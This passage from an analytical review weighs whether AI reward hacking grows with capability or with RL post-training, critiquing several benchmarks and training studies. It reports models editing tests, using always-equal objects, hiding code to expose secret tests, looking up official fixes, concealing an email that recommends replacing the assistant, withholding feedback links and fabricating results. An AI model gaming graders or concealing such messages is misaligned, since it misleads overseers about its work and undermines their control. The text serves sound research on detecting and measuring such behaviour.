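| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
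| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The tasks, detection rules, prompt and tools were the same for every model. OpenAI's reasoning models ran at their default sampling settings, while the others ran at a fixed temperature. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have constrained models that reason slowly more than the others. Neither difference looks large enough to produce the pattern in the table.

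Exploits that the detector missed are a bigger concern. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits. That result is still compatible with exploits in nearly 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than the measured exploit rate of eight of the thirteen models. If a model's exploits take an unusual form, its true rate could therefore be several percentage points above the one in the table, even for the two models measured at zero.

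### Do the more successful models hack more?

The correlation between success and exploit rate across the thirteen models is 0.26. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.34 to 0.71. Leaving out the two Claude 4.5 models raises the correlation to 0.61, and leaving out R1-Zero as well raises it to 0.85.

None of these figures is the "right" one, and dropping models because their exploit rates don't fit is a poor way to estimate anything. But the large influence of three models is informative, because their post-training is probably what sets them apart. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, while Thaman describes the Claude 4.5 models as products of a broader pipeline for safety and helpfulness. Among the other ten models, the more successful ones hack more, but they also rely more on RL for reasoning.

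The success rates range only from 76.1% to 88.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and sampling error contributes perhaps 2.3 points to each rate. We can infer at most that small differences in success predict hacking poorly among models that already solve most of these tasks. No model in the data solves as few as 10% of the tasks, where a lack of exploit skill would be most likely to show.

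Success rate is also a flawed measure of capability here because hacking can raise it. The o3 run that copied the identifiers counted as both a success and an exploit. At the extreme, if every exploit also counted as a success, subtracting the exploits would leave honest success rates of 76.1% for o3 and 67.3% for R1-Zero, and the two Claude 4.5 models' rates would not change. The correlation between honest success and exploit rate would then be −0.71. Some exploits fail the hidden grader, and some hacking models could have solved the task anyway, so the true correlation lies between this and the uncorrected value, and even its sign is uncertain in this dataset.

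### What harder tasks and better graders did

For the hard variants, Thaman made the data two to ten times larger, tightened the time and memory budgets and added hidden checks. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all thirteen models, including the two whose rates had been zero, though neither of those two increases was significant on its own.

This is better causal evidence than the comparison across models because each model is compared with itself, so neither capability nor training can explain the rise. The main reservation is that the hard variants also contain more decoys, which the paper elsewhere lists among the material an agent might misuse. Opportunities for an exploit may therefore have grown along with the work needed to solve the task honestly.

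If models hack more when the honest route gets longer, then a model that finds honest work easier should hack less, other things being equal. This is only indirect evidence that skill at honest work reduces hacking, since a more capable model would usually find the exploit easier too. Exploit rates also jumped when chains reached five steps. The fifth step in each family is the first whose result the model cannot check itself, so uncertainty about success may matter as well as the amount of work.

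Thaman then hardened the environment by moving metadata out of reach, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying individual steps and protecting the grading files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The largest reduction from any single measure came from protecting the grader, which brought the rate to 3.8% by itself. (The 6.5% baseline is higher than 4.6%, the plain average of the standard rates in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference. An even mix of standard and hard tasks would give about 6.9%.)

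The hack rate fell eightfold with no change to any model, so comparing hack rates across benchmarks can be misleading. If someone tests an older model in an environment that is easy to exploit and a newer one in a hardened environment, the difference in environments could easily hide any effect of capability or RL.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero comes closest to isolating the effect of RL. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, yet V3 exploited the benchmark in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Differences in pretraining, which confound most comparisons between companies, cannot explain that gap.

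A crude calculation suggests that the small difference in success can't explain the 13.3-point gap in exploitation between R1-Zero and V3 either. R1-Zero succeeded 3.4 points more often than V3. Across the thirteen models, each extra point of success is associated with about 0.3 points more exploitation, or 0.9 points if the three unusual models are excluded. Even at the higher rate, the difference in success would account for only about 3 points of the gap.

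The remaining differences between V3 and R1-Zero are all in post-training. DeepSeek's technical report describes training V3 with supervised fine-tuning and then RL. It also describes distilling reasoning from an R1-series model into V3 by training V3 on that model's outputs. R1-Zero's RL started directly from the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, and was not followed by training for helpfulness or harmlessness. That RL also used about twenty times as many GPU-hours as all of V3's post-training.

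R1-Zero had far more RL, but it also lacked worked examples of good behaviour and any training that might have discouraged cheating. Either absence could have raised its exploit rate. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational and does not claim to have isolated the effect of RL, but does treat the result as strong evidence that exploits are associated with RL-dominated post-training.

Some of the reported rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of observations. Each model attempted ten instances of each of the four families, with six steps per instance, which makes 60 observations per family and 240 in total. Another 35 chains bring the total to 275. The confidence intervals fit this count, since 2 exploits in 275 would give V3's published interval of 0.1% to 2.6%. But the paper also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in the individual families, and 2 exploits could not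 produce a rate above zero in all four.

The stated design cannot produce those rates. With 60 to 70 observations in a family, a single exploit gives a rate of at least 1.4%. A rate of 0.4% would require about 250 observations in that family. One exploit in each of the four families would make the overall rate about 1.5%, not 0.6%. The published figures may come from more runs than the paper describes, or from a weighting it does not explain.

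Relying on the family-by-family breakdown would be unwise until that is resolved. The overall gap is harder to dismiss, because R1-Zero's rate would still be more than nine times V3's if V3 had 4 exploits in 275 observations instead of 2.

On the hard variants, V3's hacking rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. The gap between them widened from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, but the ratio fell from about 23 to less than 6. Even for this one pair of models, the difference in post-training does not multiply hacking by a constant factor.

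Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where the model that leans more towards RL for reasoning also has the higher exploit rate. These comparisons add only limited support, because if either direction were equally likely, all four companies would show this pattern by chance one time in sixteen. At OpenAI and Google, the models with more emphasis on RL also have higher success rates, so the original confound remains.

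Anthropic's models are the exception, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more successful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hacks less. But the paper classifies 3.7 Sonnet as the RL-leaning model based on its training style, not on a measured amount of RL, and Anthropic may well have used more RL on Sonnet 4.5.

### Four models before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) claims more directly that RL increases hacking, which it calls "specification gaming". It measures hacking in finished models, not during training.

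Two of the eight settings use programming problems with one incorrect test, and two use multiple-choice questions in which a bad answer earns the higher score. In a fifth, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In a sixth, a model must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and a loose checker will accept an invented summary. In the last two, a customer-service agent can protect its rating by withholding the feedback link from angry customers, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

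Most of these exploits take little skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, so that they could test whether both weak and strong models were inclined to cheat. Among the leading commercial models, Grok 4 had the highest average rate of specification gaming, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. All of these models gamed their specifications at least sometimes in most of the settings.

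That ranking is not what supports the claim about RL. The support comes from comparing the two models in each of four pairs:

- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- two versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think, one from before its preference training and RL and one from after

In each pair, the model with more reasoning training gamed more often. The relative increase in the gaming rate ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170% for the most affected pair, and was 56% for DeepSeek. The average rate across models rose in seven of the eight settings.

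*(An inaccuracy in the paper's list affects the first pair: it says that the second model was trained from the first, but DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's pretrained base, and its recipe included supervised fine-tuning as well as RL.)*

Comparing these pairs is better than ranking commercial models because the two models in each pair share their pretraining. The comparison measures roughly the total effect of reasoning training, including any effect on capability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, where a model that gets stuck cannot hack. Part of the increase in hacking must therefore come from models becoming able to carry out the exploit.

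The rate of reward hacking rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Choosing the rewarded answer to a multiple-choice question takes hardly any skill, so the smaller figure is probably the better measure of how much the inclination to hack changed. This inference is uncertain because the coding settings also resemble the RL tasks more closely, so a habit that RL reinforced in programming would show up there first.

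In the OLMo pair, the earlier model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both of which had received heavy RL. If imitation passes on a tendency to hack, the comparison understates the effect of RL. But the later model also received preference training, which may account for some of the 32% increase.

The 56% increase from V3 to R1 is hard to compare with the 23-fold increase from V3 to R1-Zero in Thaman's benchmark. The two studies used different tasks with different baseline rates, and a ratio can be enormous when the baseline is under 1%. The gap would fit the idea that R1-Zero hacks more largely because it lacked the fine-tuning that R1 had, but testing V3, R1 and R1-Zero on the same tasks would be far more informative.

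The same study also changed how long a model could reason before answering, which can vary performance without changing the weights. Every model gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped in three of six cases and each model had at least one setting where the effect went the other way. The two Claude models gamed the most, or close to it, with no reasoning. Because training was fixed, the results are weak evidence that making a model perform better at the time of use can increase hacking. But extra reasoning differs from extra capability from pretraining, because it gives the model more time to inspect the grader as well as to solve the task.

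The hack rates for the feedback link and the email assistant are biased slightly upward. Each is a difference between two conditions, with negative values set to zero, so random variation will give even a perfectly honest model a positive rate about half the time. This shouldn't reverse the main result, but it makes low rates in those two settings hard to interpret.

### Tasks with no honest solution

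*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids having to judge which passes are hacks. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. An altered test might expect the wrong answer for one input, or two different answers for the same input. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification, so any pass counts as cheating. Within each benchmark, eight models used the same scaffold, which is the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and returns the results of its actions.

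On the altered SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more often. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 76% of the tasks with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Among Anthropic's models, however, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The benchmark's design makes it less surprising that more capable models generally cheat more. A capable model usually has less reason to cheat because it can solve the task, but these tasks can't be passed honestly. The benchmark also counts only cheating that works, so models that cheat clumsily get lower rates. For both reasons, we would expect capable models to score worse unless their training had taught them not to cheat. The result therefore helps predict what models do when they get stuck, but not how often they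 cheat on tasks they could solve.

Differences between models also depended heavily on the prompt. On the contradictory version of the simpler benchmark, GPT-5 and o3 cheated at similar rates, both above 85%, under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

Letting models flag a task for human attention and end the attempt had a similar effect. GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate, which started at 50%, changed much less. GPT-5's rate was therefore slightly higher than Opus 4.1's without this option and presumably much lower with it, although neither model had changed.

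How often a model cheats also depends on which exploits are available. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, whereas OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as objects that compare as equal to any value. Making the tests read-only prevents editing but doesn't block such objects. A ranking made with editable tests may therefore reflect each model's preferred exploit as much as its general tendency to cheat.

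### Newer models and the records of their developers

When METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so much that its capability became hard to measure (METR, 2026). In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, though its summary doesn't give a rate.

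METR's usual measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol depended on how the evaluators counted cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
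| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating counted as failure. If the two models are similarly capable, their different cheating rates point towards training as the explanation. But this measure may understate Sol's capability, because it penalises Sol for every task that it cheated on and might have solved honestly. Capability estimates become less certain the more a model cheats, so a plot of cheating against capability is least reliable for the models that cheat most, and those models would determine its slope.

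Developers run their own tests and report some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", but the quoted passage doesn't give a rate. Anthropic has published exploit rates for its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the details are limited and the tests are private. Outsiders therefore cannot use these tests on other companies' models.

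Unlike outside evaluators, a developer can see what its own graders rewarded. Anthropic attributes some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to write code for particular test cases to RL that rewarded this behaviour. This attribution is more direct evidence about a cause than a hack rate is, although outsiders cannot verify it.

Reward hacking fell in the most recent model generations after appearing to rise steadily. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs for the data company Scale AI. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, they compared models only on tasks that every model in the comparison had passed. The share of these tasks with a confirmed hack rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68%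 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the fall came from fewer models looking up the official fix in the project's history. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute this to better alignment, because they did not standardise access to that history or to the internet, and an unnoticed configuration change might have removed the exploit. The scaffolds also differed, with Anthropic's models running in Claude Code and OpenAI's in SWE-agent.

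Selection explains less of the change. A model that stops cheating on a task it can't solve will fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the tasks, compared with 49 for Fable 5. On those 36 tasks, Fable 5's hacking rate was still 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. The number of attempts could also matter. A task counted as hacked if any passing attempt on it was a hack, so a model with more attempts had more chances to be counted as hacking.

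In two newer rankings too, some of the most advanced models were among those that cheated least. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in the security company Gray Swan's tests on 25 scenarios, hack rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, and Grok reached 78%.

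Whether a company's models look honest evidently depends on which kinds of cheating a test includes. OpenAI's models did best in Gray Swan's scenarios, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the second-lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, at 39%, so any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least that often.

### What the comparisons can rule out

The studies differ in how much they kept the same across models:

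| Study | Test | Detector | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Same | Same rules for every log | Same, apart from sampling settings |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Same, except that OLMo skipped data entry | Same criteria in each setting | Same prompts in each setting |
| Zhong and colleagues | Same within each benchmark | Any pass counts as cheating | Same within each benchmark |
| METR | Standard suite of software tasks | One definition of cheating | Same for the comparison of cheating rates |
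| Luo and colleagues | Tasks that all compared models passed | Same procedure, using AI judges | Different between companies, with varying access |

The better-controlled comparisons refute the rule that a more capable model always hacks more. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate in Thaman's benchmark and no detected exploits, while o3 was nearly as successful and hacked in 11.8% of cases. The newer Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* are a second counterexample. The two benchmarks use very different tasks, so a quirk of one is unlikely to explain both results.

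A counterexample to that rule does not show that capability has no effect on hacking, or that it reduces hacking. Anthropic's post-training could have suppressed hacking by more than the extra capability increased it. Capability would then still raise the hack rate among models with identical training, but comparing the released models would not reveal this. Capability might also reduce hacking in every model, while heavier RL more than cancels that reduction in OpenAI's o-series.

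Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are similarly cautious in *EvalSafetyGap*, which reviews 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They decline to infer a general effect of scale from hack rates across models, because such rates do not separate scale from training, prompting, architecture or task choice. They call the DeepSeek siblings "suggestive evidence" about post-training in one model family. That seems right for V3 and R1-Zero. The four pairs of models from before and after reasoning training somewhat strengthen the case that this training has an effect, since the difference was in the same direction in every pair.

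But even in those pairs, RL is confounded with the capability it produced, and usually with other changes to post-training. Adding another fifty commercial models to the rankings would mainly give a more precise estimate of the association between hacking and a company's style of training, and would not remove this confounding.

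## What happens when models differ in capability but train in the same environment?

Researchers can remove much of this confounding by running the RL themselves. They can train several sizes of one model family on the same tasks, with the same grader, algorithm and number of steps, and compare how often the trained models hack. If the larger models hack more, the cause cannot be a longer RL run or graders that were easier to fool.

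### What an identical recipe holds constant

The earlier example of a weak and a strong model lacked two combinations, a weak model with a lot of RL and a strong model with little. This design can largely supply both. Training every model size in the same way produces the first. Testing every size before training comes close to the second, although most open models have already had some RL from their developer.

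The difference in reward hacking between model sizes at the end of training is the total effect of size under that recipe. It includes the effects of any differences in how skilled the models are at honest work and at exploits, and in how quickly they learn from reward.

However, parameter count is only a proxy for capability. Models of different sizes in the same family may also differ in how much text they were pretrained on and how they were post-trained. Researchers therefore need to check that the larger models are better at the task. In one of the studies below, they were not.

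Training models for the same number of steps does not guarantee equal optimisation either. The same learning rate can move a small model a long way from its starting point and a large model much less. Researchers could tune the learning rate for each size, but then the training recipe would differ between models. I don't think there is a neutral choice, so the best a study can do is report how far each model moved.

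A model's size can also affect how often it hacks before RL. Suppose a small model hacks in 0.1% of rollouts before RL and a large one in 5%, and each training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of hacking in both. The large model reaches a 50% hack rate after about 30 steps and the small one after about 70. At step 50 their hack rates are 89% and 13%, even though RL has raised the log-odds by the same amount in both. By step 120 both rates exceed 99%. A study would therefore find a large effect of size if it measured hacking only at step 50, but almost none if it measured only at step 120.

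### Driving, dosing and Atari

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used an early version of this design, with small neural networks instead of language models. The agents controlled cars in a traffic simulator, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and played the Atari game Riverraid. They trained on nine flawed "proxy" rewards, and Pan and colleagues then scored them on a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted.

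As Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxy rewards. In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, which they call a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the merging cars, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the others stuck on the ramp.

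Greater size did not always have this effect. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score.

Pan and colleagues conclude that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards. But they count training time as a capability, along with network size, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. They group all four under "optimization power", the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. With this definition, "more capable agents hack more" would be true even if only longer training mattered, so the claim can't be used to distinguish the capability hypothesis from the RL hypothesis.

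Pan and colleagues' Riverraid results suggest that the distinction between network size and amount of training matters. One proxy penalised jerky movement too little, and the paper lists no fall in true reward for it as networks grew. But when they varied the number of training steps on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward first rose and then fell, so more training produced hacking where a larger network apparently did not.

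Even the comparisons across network sizes do not isolate capability. These agents had no pretraining, so they learned everything they could do from RL on the proxy. If a larger network reaches a higher proxy reward in the same number of steps, it has become more capable and has also been optimised more effectively, and no test before training could separate the two.

The experiment on action precision avoids part of this problem. Pan and colleagues kept the network the same size and rounded the accelerations it chose for its cars to a coarser or finer grid. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. Both experiments changed what the agent could perceive or do without enlarging the network, but these changes may also have made new exploits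 possible, so they are not pure changes in skill.

### Two sizes of policy against a learned grader

The rise-and-fall law for true reward comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they trained the policy, the model that writes the answers, against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

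For RL, they found that the gold score followed this formula:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the gold score relative to the policy before RL, $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the starting one. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between them. Two coefficients are fitted to the data: $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ describes how much the gold score rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces that gain. The formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

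The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at a distance of $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain there is $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain is about 1.8. The gold score returns to its starting value at a distance of $e \times d^*$, or about 12.2, although the proxy score may still be rising.

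Most of the experiments varied the proxy reward model. Increasing its size smoothly lowered $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ nearly unchanged, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and reduced the decline in true reward. More preference data also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the study found no explicit scaling law for the amount of data.

In a brief test of policy size, Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from RL. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If that gap measures how much a policy exploits its grader, as they suggest, a fivefold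 increase in policy size hardly changed the exploitation.

That result is for equal KL divergence. At an equal number of steps, the larger policy had the *lower* divergence, so it had not moved as far along the curve. Under the formula, the gain as a fraction of its peak is $x(1 - \ln x)$, where $x = d/d^*$. Gao and colleagues report that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to steps. Suppose two policies have the same curve, but $d$ grows 20% more slowly for the larger one. When the smaller policy has lost its entire gain, the larger one still has about 49% of its peak gain. The larger policy therefore seems much more resistant to overoptimisation when compared at equal steps, even though the two are identical at equal KL divergence.

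The weak effect of policy size might not carry over to exploits that require skill. Overoptimising a reward model mostly means drifting towards answers that it scores too highly, such as increasingly long ones, and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters can do that. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a grader, and they warn that the trends might break down once models can. They also tested only two policy sizes.

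*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller, less capable models relied more on simple features such as length, which are very easy to exploit. Models that training kept closer to their starting point also relied more on these features.

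### Four sizes of a model that answers questions about images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text, at 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model saw an image with a question and had to answer if the request was benign or refuse if it was risky. Every size went through the same supervised fine-tuning and then RL with GRPO.

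They compared three rewards. The outcome-only reward checked whether the model had refused and whether refusal was right for that image, but not what an answer contained. The answer-aware reward added points for using words from a reference answer. A third reward also gave points for mentioning objects that appeared in the image, which it checked by matching keywords. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which outputs were hacks. These are the results on images with clear labels:

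| Parameters | Hack rate, outcome-only | Hack rate, answer-aware | Hack rate, answer-aware with image keywords | Answer-aware outputs worse than before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Larger models had lower hack rates under all three rewards. With only 320 test questions, each rate has a standard error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. Under the outcome-only reward, the drop from 2 to 8 billion parameters is therefore well beyond what chance would explain, but the further drop to 32 billion is not. Adding ambiguous images to the data raised the hack rate under the answer-aware reward at every size, but the smallest model still had the highest rate (30.6%) and the largest had the lowest (15.8%).

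Changing the reward affected hacking about as much as changing the model's size. The 4-billion-parameter model hacked slightly less under the answer-aware reward than the 32-billion-parameter model did under the outcome-only reward. The keyword check slightly increased hacking at all four sizes, presumably because a model could satisfy it by naming objects without using them. In a separate chart task, where a large model judged whether the answer was grounded in the image, adding visual evidence to the reward lowered the hack rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

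### Why did the larger models refuse less?

Yao and colleagues attribute much of the hacking to a reward that favours refusal. But the outcome-only reward does not favour refusing an image that the model recognises as benign. It gives 1.5 points for answering a benign request and −1.5 for refusing it, compared with −3 for answering a risky request and 3 for refusing it. For a model that assigns a probability $q$ to the request being risky, refusing has the higher expected score when:

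$$3q - 1.5(1-q) > -3q + 1.5(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Of the 649 requests in the training data, 234 (36%) were risky. A model that could not tell risky requests from benign ones at all would therefore do best by refusing everything. The reward also deducts 0.01 points per word, which further favours short refusals. With a 100-word answer and an 8-word refusal, refusing is better whenever $q$ exceeds about 23%.

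A model that can tell risky requests from benign ones earns more reward by answering the benign ones than by refusing everything. I suspect this explains much of the trend, since larger models are presumably better at recognising risky requests. If so, they rely less on the shortcut of blanket refusal because they can do the task properly, but the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

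Slower optimisation could also contribute. The paper lists the same hyperparameters for all model sizes, including the learning rate, five passes through the data and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of about 26,000 rollouts per model. The only listed difference is that the 2-billion-parameter model used 4-bit precision during supervised fine-tuning, which may have given it a worse start but cannot explain the fall in hacking from the 4-billion to the 8-billion model. The training recipe was therefore well matched. But if the larger Qwen models changed less per step, as Gao and colleagues' larger policy did, they may have hacked less partly because they had in effect been optimised less.

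The hack rates were also measured only after RL, so they don't show how much RL changed them. To address this, Yao and colleagues calculated the hack rate among outputs that scored higher than the same model's output before RL. This rate exceeded the overall hack rate for both the smallest and the largest model, and they conclude that RL was creating new failures. Their conclusion is plausible, but the measure does not account for whether the earlier output was already a hack. Subtracting each model's hack rate before RL from its rate after RL would measure the change more directly.

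The judge may also have missed subtler hacks, especially by the larger models. Under the outcome-only reward, it rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's outputs as worse than those before RL but labelled only 18.3% as hacks, so at least 36.6% became worse without being labelled as hacks. The reward gives full marks for any non-refusal on a benign image and deducts points for length, so the model may have learned to give thin answers.

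The judge's instructions focus on generic answers, unnecessary refusals and short templates. They don't mention invented visual evidence, which Yao and colleagues name as one of the main kinds of hacking in their study. A larger model that switched from crude refusals to plausible but unfounded answers could therefore look more honest by this measure. Scaling looks less beneficial in the judge's quality scores than in the hack rates. Under the outcome-only reward, RL lowered average quality by 0.98 points out of 10 at 2 billion parameters and still lowered it by 0.64 at 32 billion. Under the answer-aware reward, RL raised average quality at every size, but by only 0.01 points at 8 billion.

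### When the effect of size depends on the algorithm

In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with a reward of 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for a near match and −1 for anything else, whatever the image showed. They compared GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group but does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that changes how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities.

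With DAPO, the hack rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%, and with GRPO it ranged from 48% to 53%. A study using only one of these algorithms could therefore have found either that larger models hack less (DAPO) or that size has no effect (RLOO).

Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models can keep their answers diverse under DAPO's limits on updates. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that larger models collapse into refusal more slowly under DAPO. A model that refuses everything is right on the risky images, so its hack rate cannot go much above the share of images that it should have answered. The rates of 67–68% under RLOO and 67.2% for the smallest model under DAPO are close enough that they may mark this ceiling. If so, every RLOO model had already collapsed into refusal, and the larger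 DAPO models had not yet done so after two passes through 500 prompts. The training curves for the 2-billion-parameter model are consistent with this, because RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Longer runs would show which explanation is right.

### Models that think before they answer

Researchers can also vary capability without changing the number of parameters. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained pairs of models that differed in whether they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Both models in a pair started from the same model and learned from the same example answers, but the non-thinking model's examples had the reasoning removed. Both then went through RL with the same prompts and reward model. After RL, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B was moderately better, averaging 35.4 on three chat benchmarks compared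 with 32.1 for the non-thinking version.

To test for reward hacking, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the RL with a planted flaw. Any answer that contained the word "absolutely" received a bonus equal to half a standard deviation of the reward. The share of rollouts containing the word changed as follows:

| Training step | Non-thinking model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
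| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model found the bonus sooner. A higher starting rate cannot explain this, since it used the word less often than the other model before training. The two models were 77 points apart at step 70, but the difference had almost vanished by step 100. Thinking made hacking start perhaps 30 steps earlier and made practically no difference to the final rate.

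Capability may not have caused the earlier onset. A thinking model produces more text per rollout, so the same number of training steps uses more compute, and each update may also move the model further from its starting point. The exploit also takes no skill once a model has found it by chance. Because an excellent answer can also contain the word "absolutely", being better at the task does not protect a model against this hack.

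In the ordinary runs without the planted bonus, neither type of model hacked more on every measure. RL added 6.8 bullet points per answer for the non-thinking model and 3.1 for the thinking one. The share of answers that praised themselves rose by 11 percentage points for the non-thinking model and 22 for the thinking one, and the share ending with a hook to keep the user talking rose by 18 and 23 percentage points. Both models' answers lengthened by about the same amount. These features are only possible signs of hacking, because some users want bullet points, but they suggest that capability can change which flaws a model exploits as well as how many.

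### Reward loops in text gridworlds

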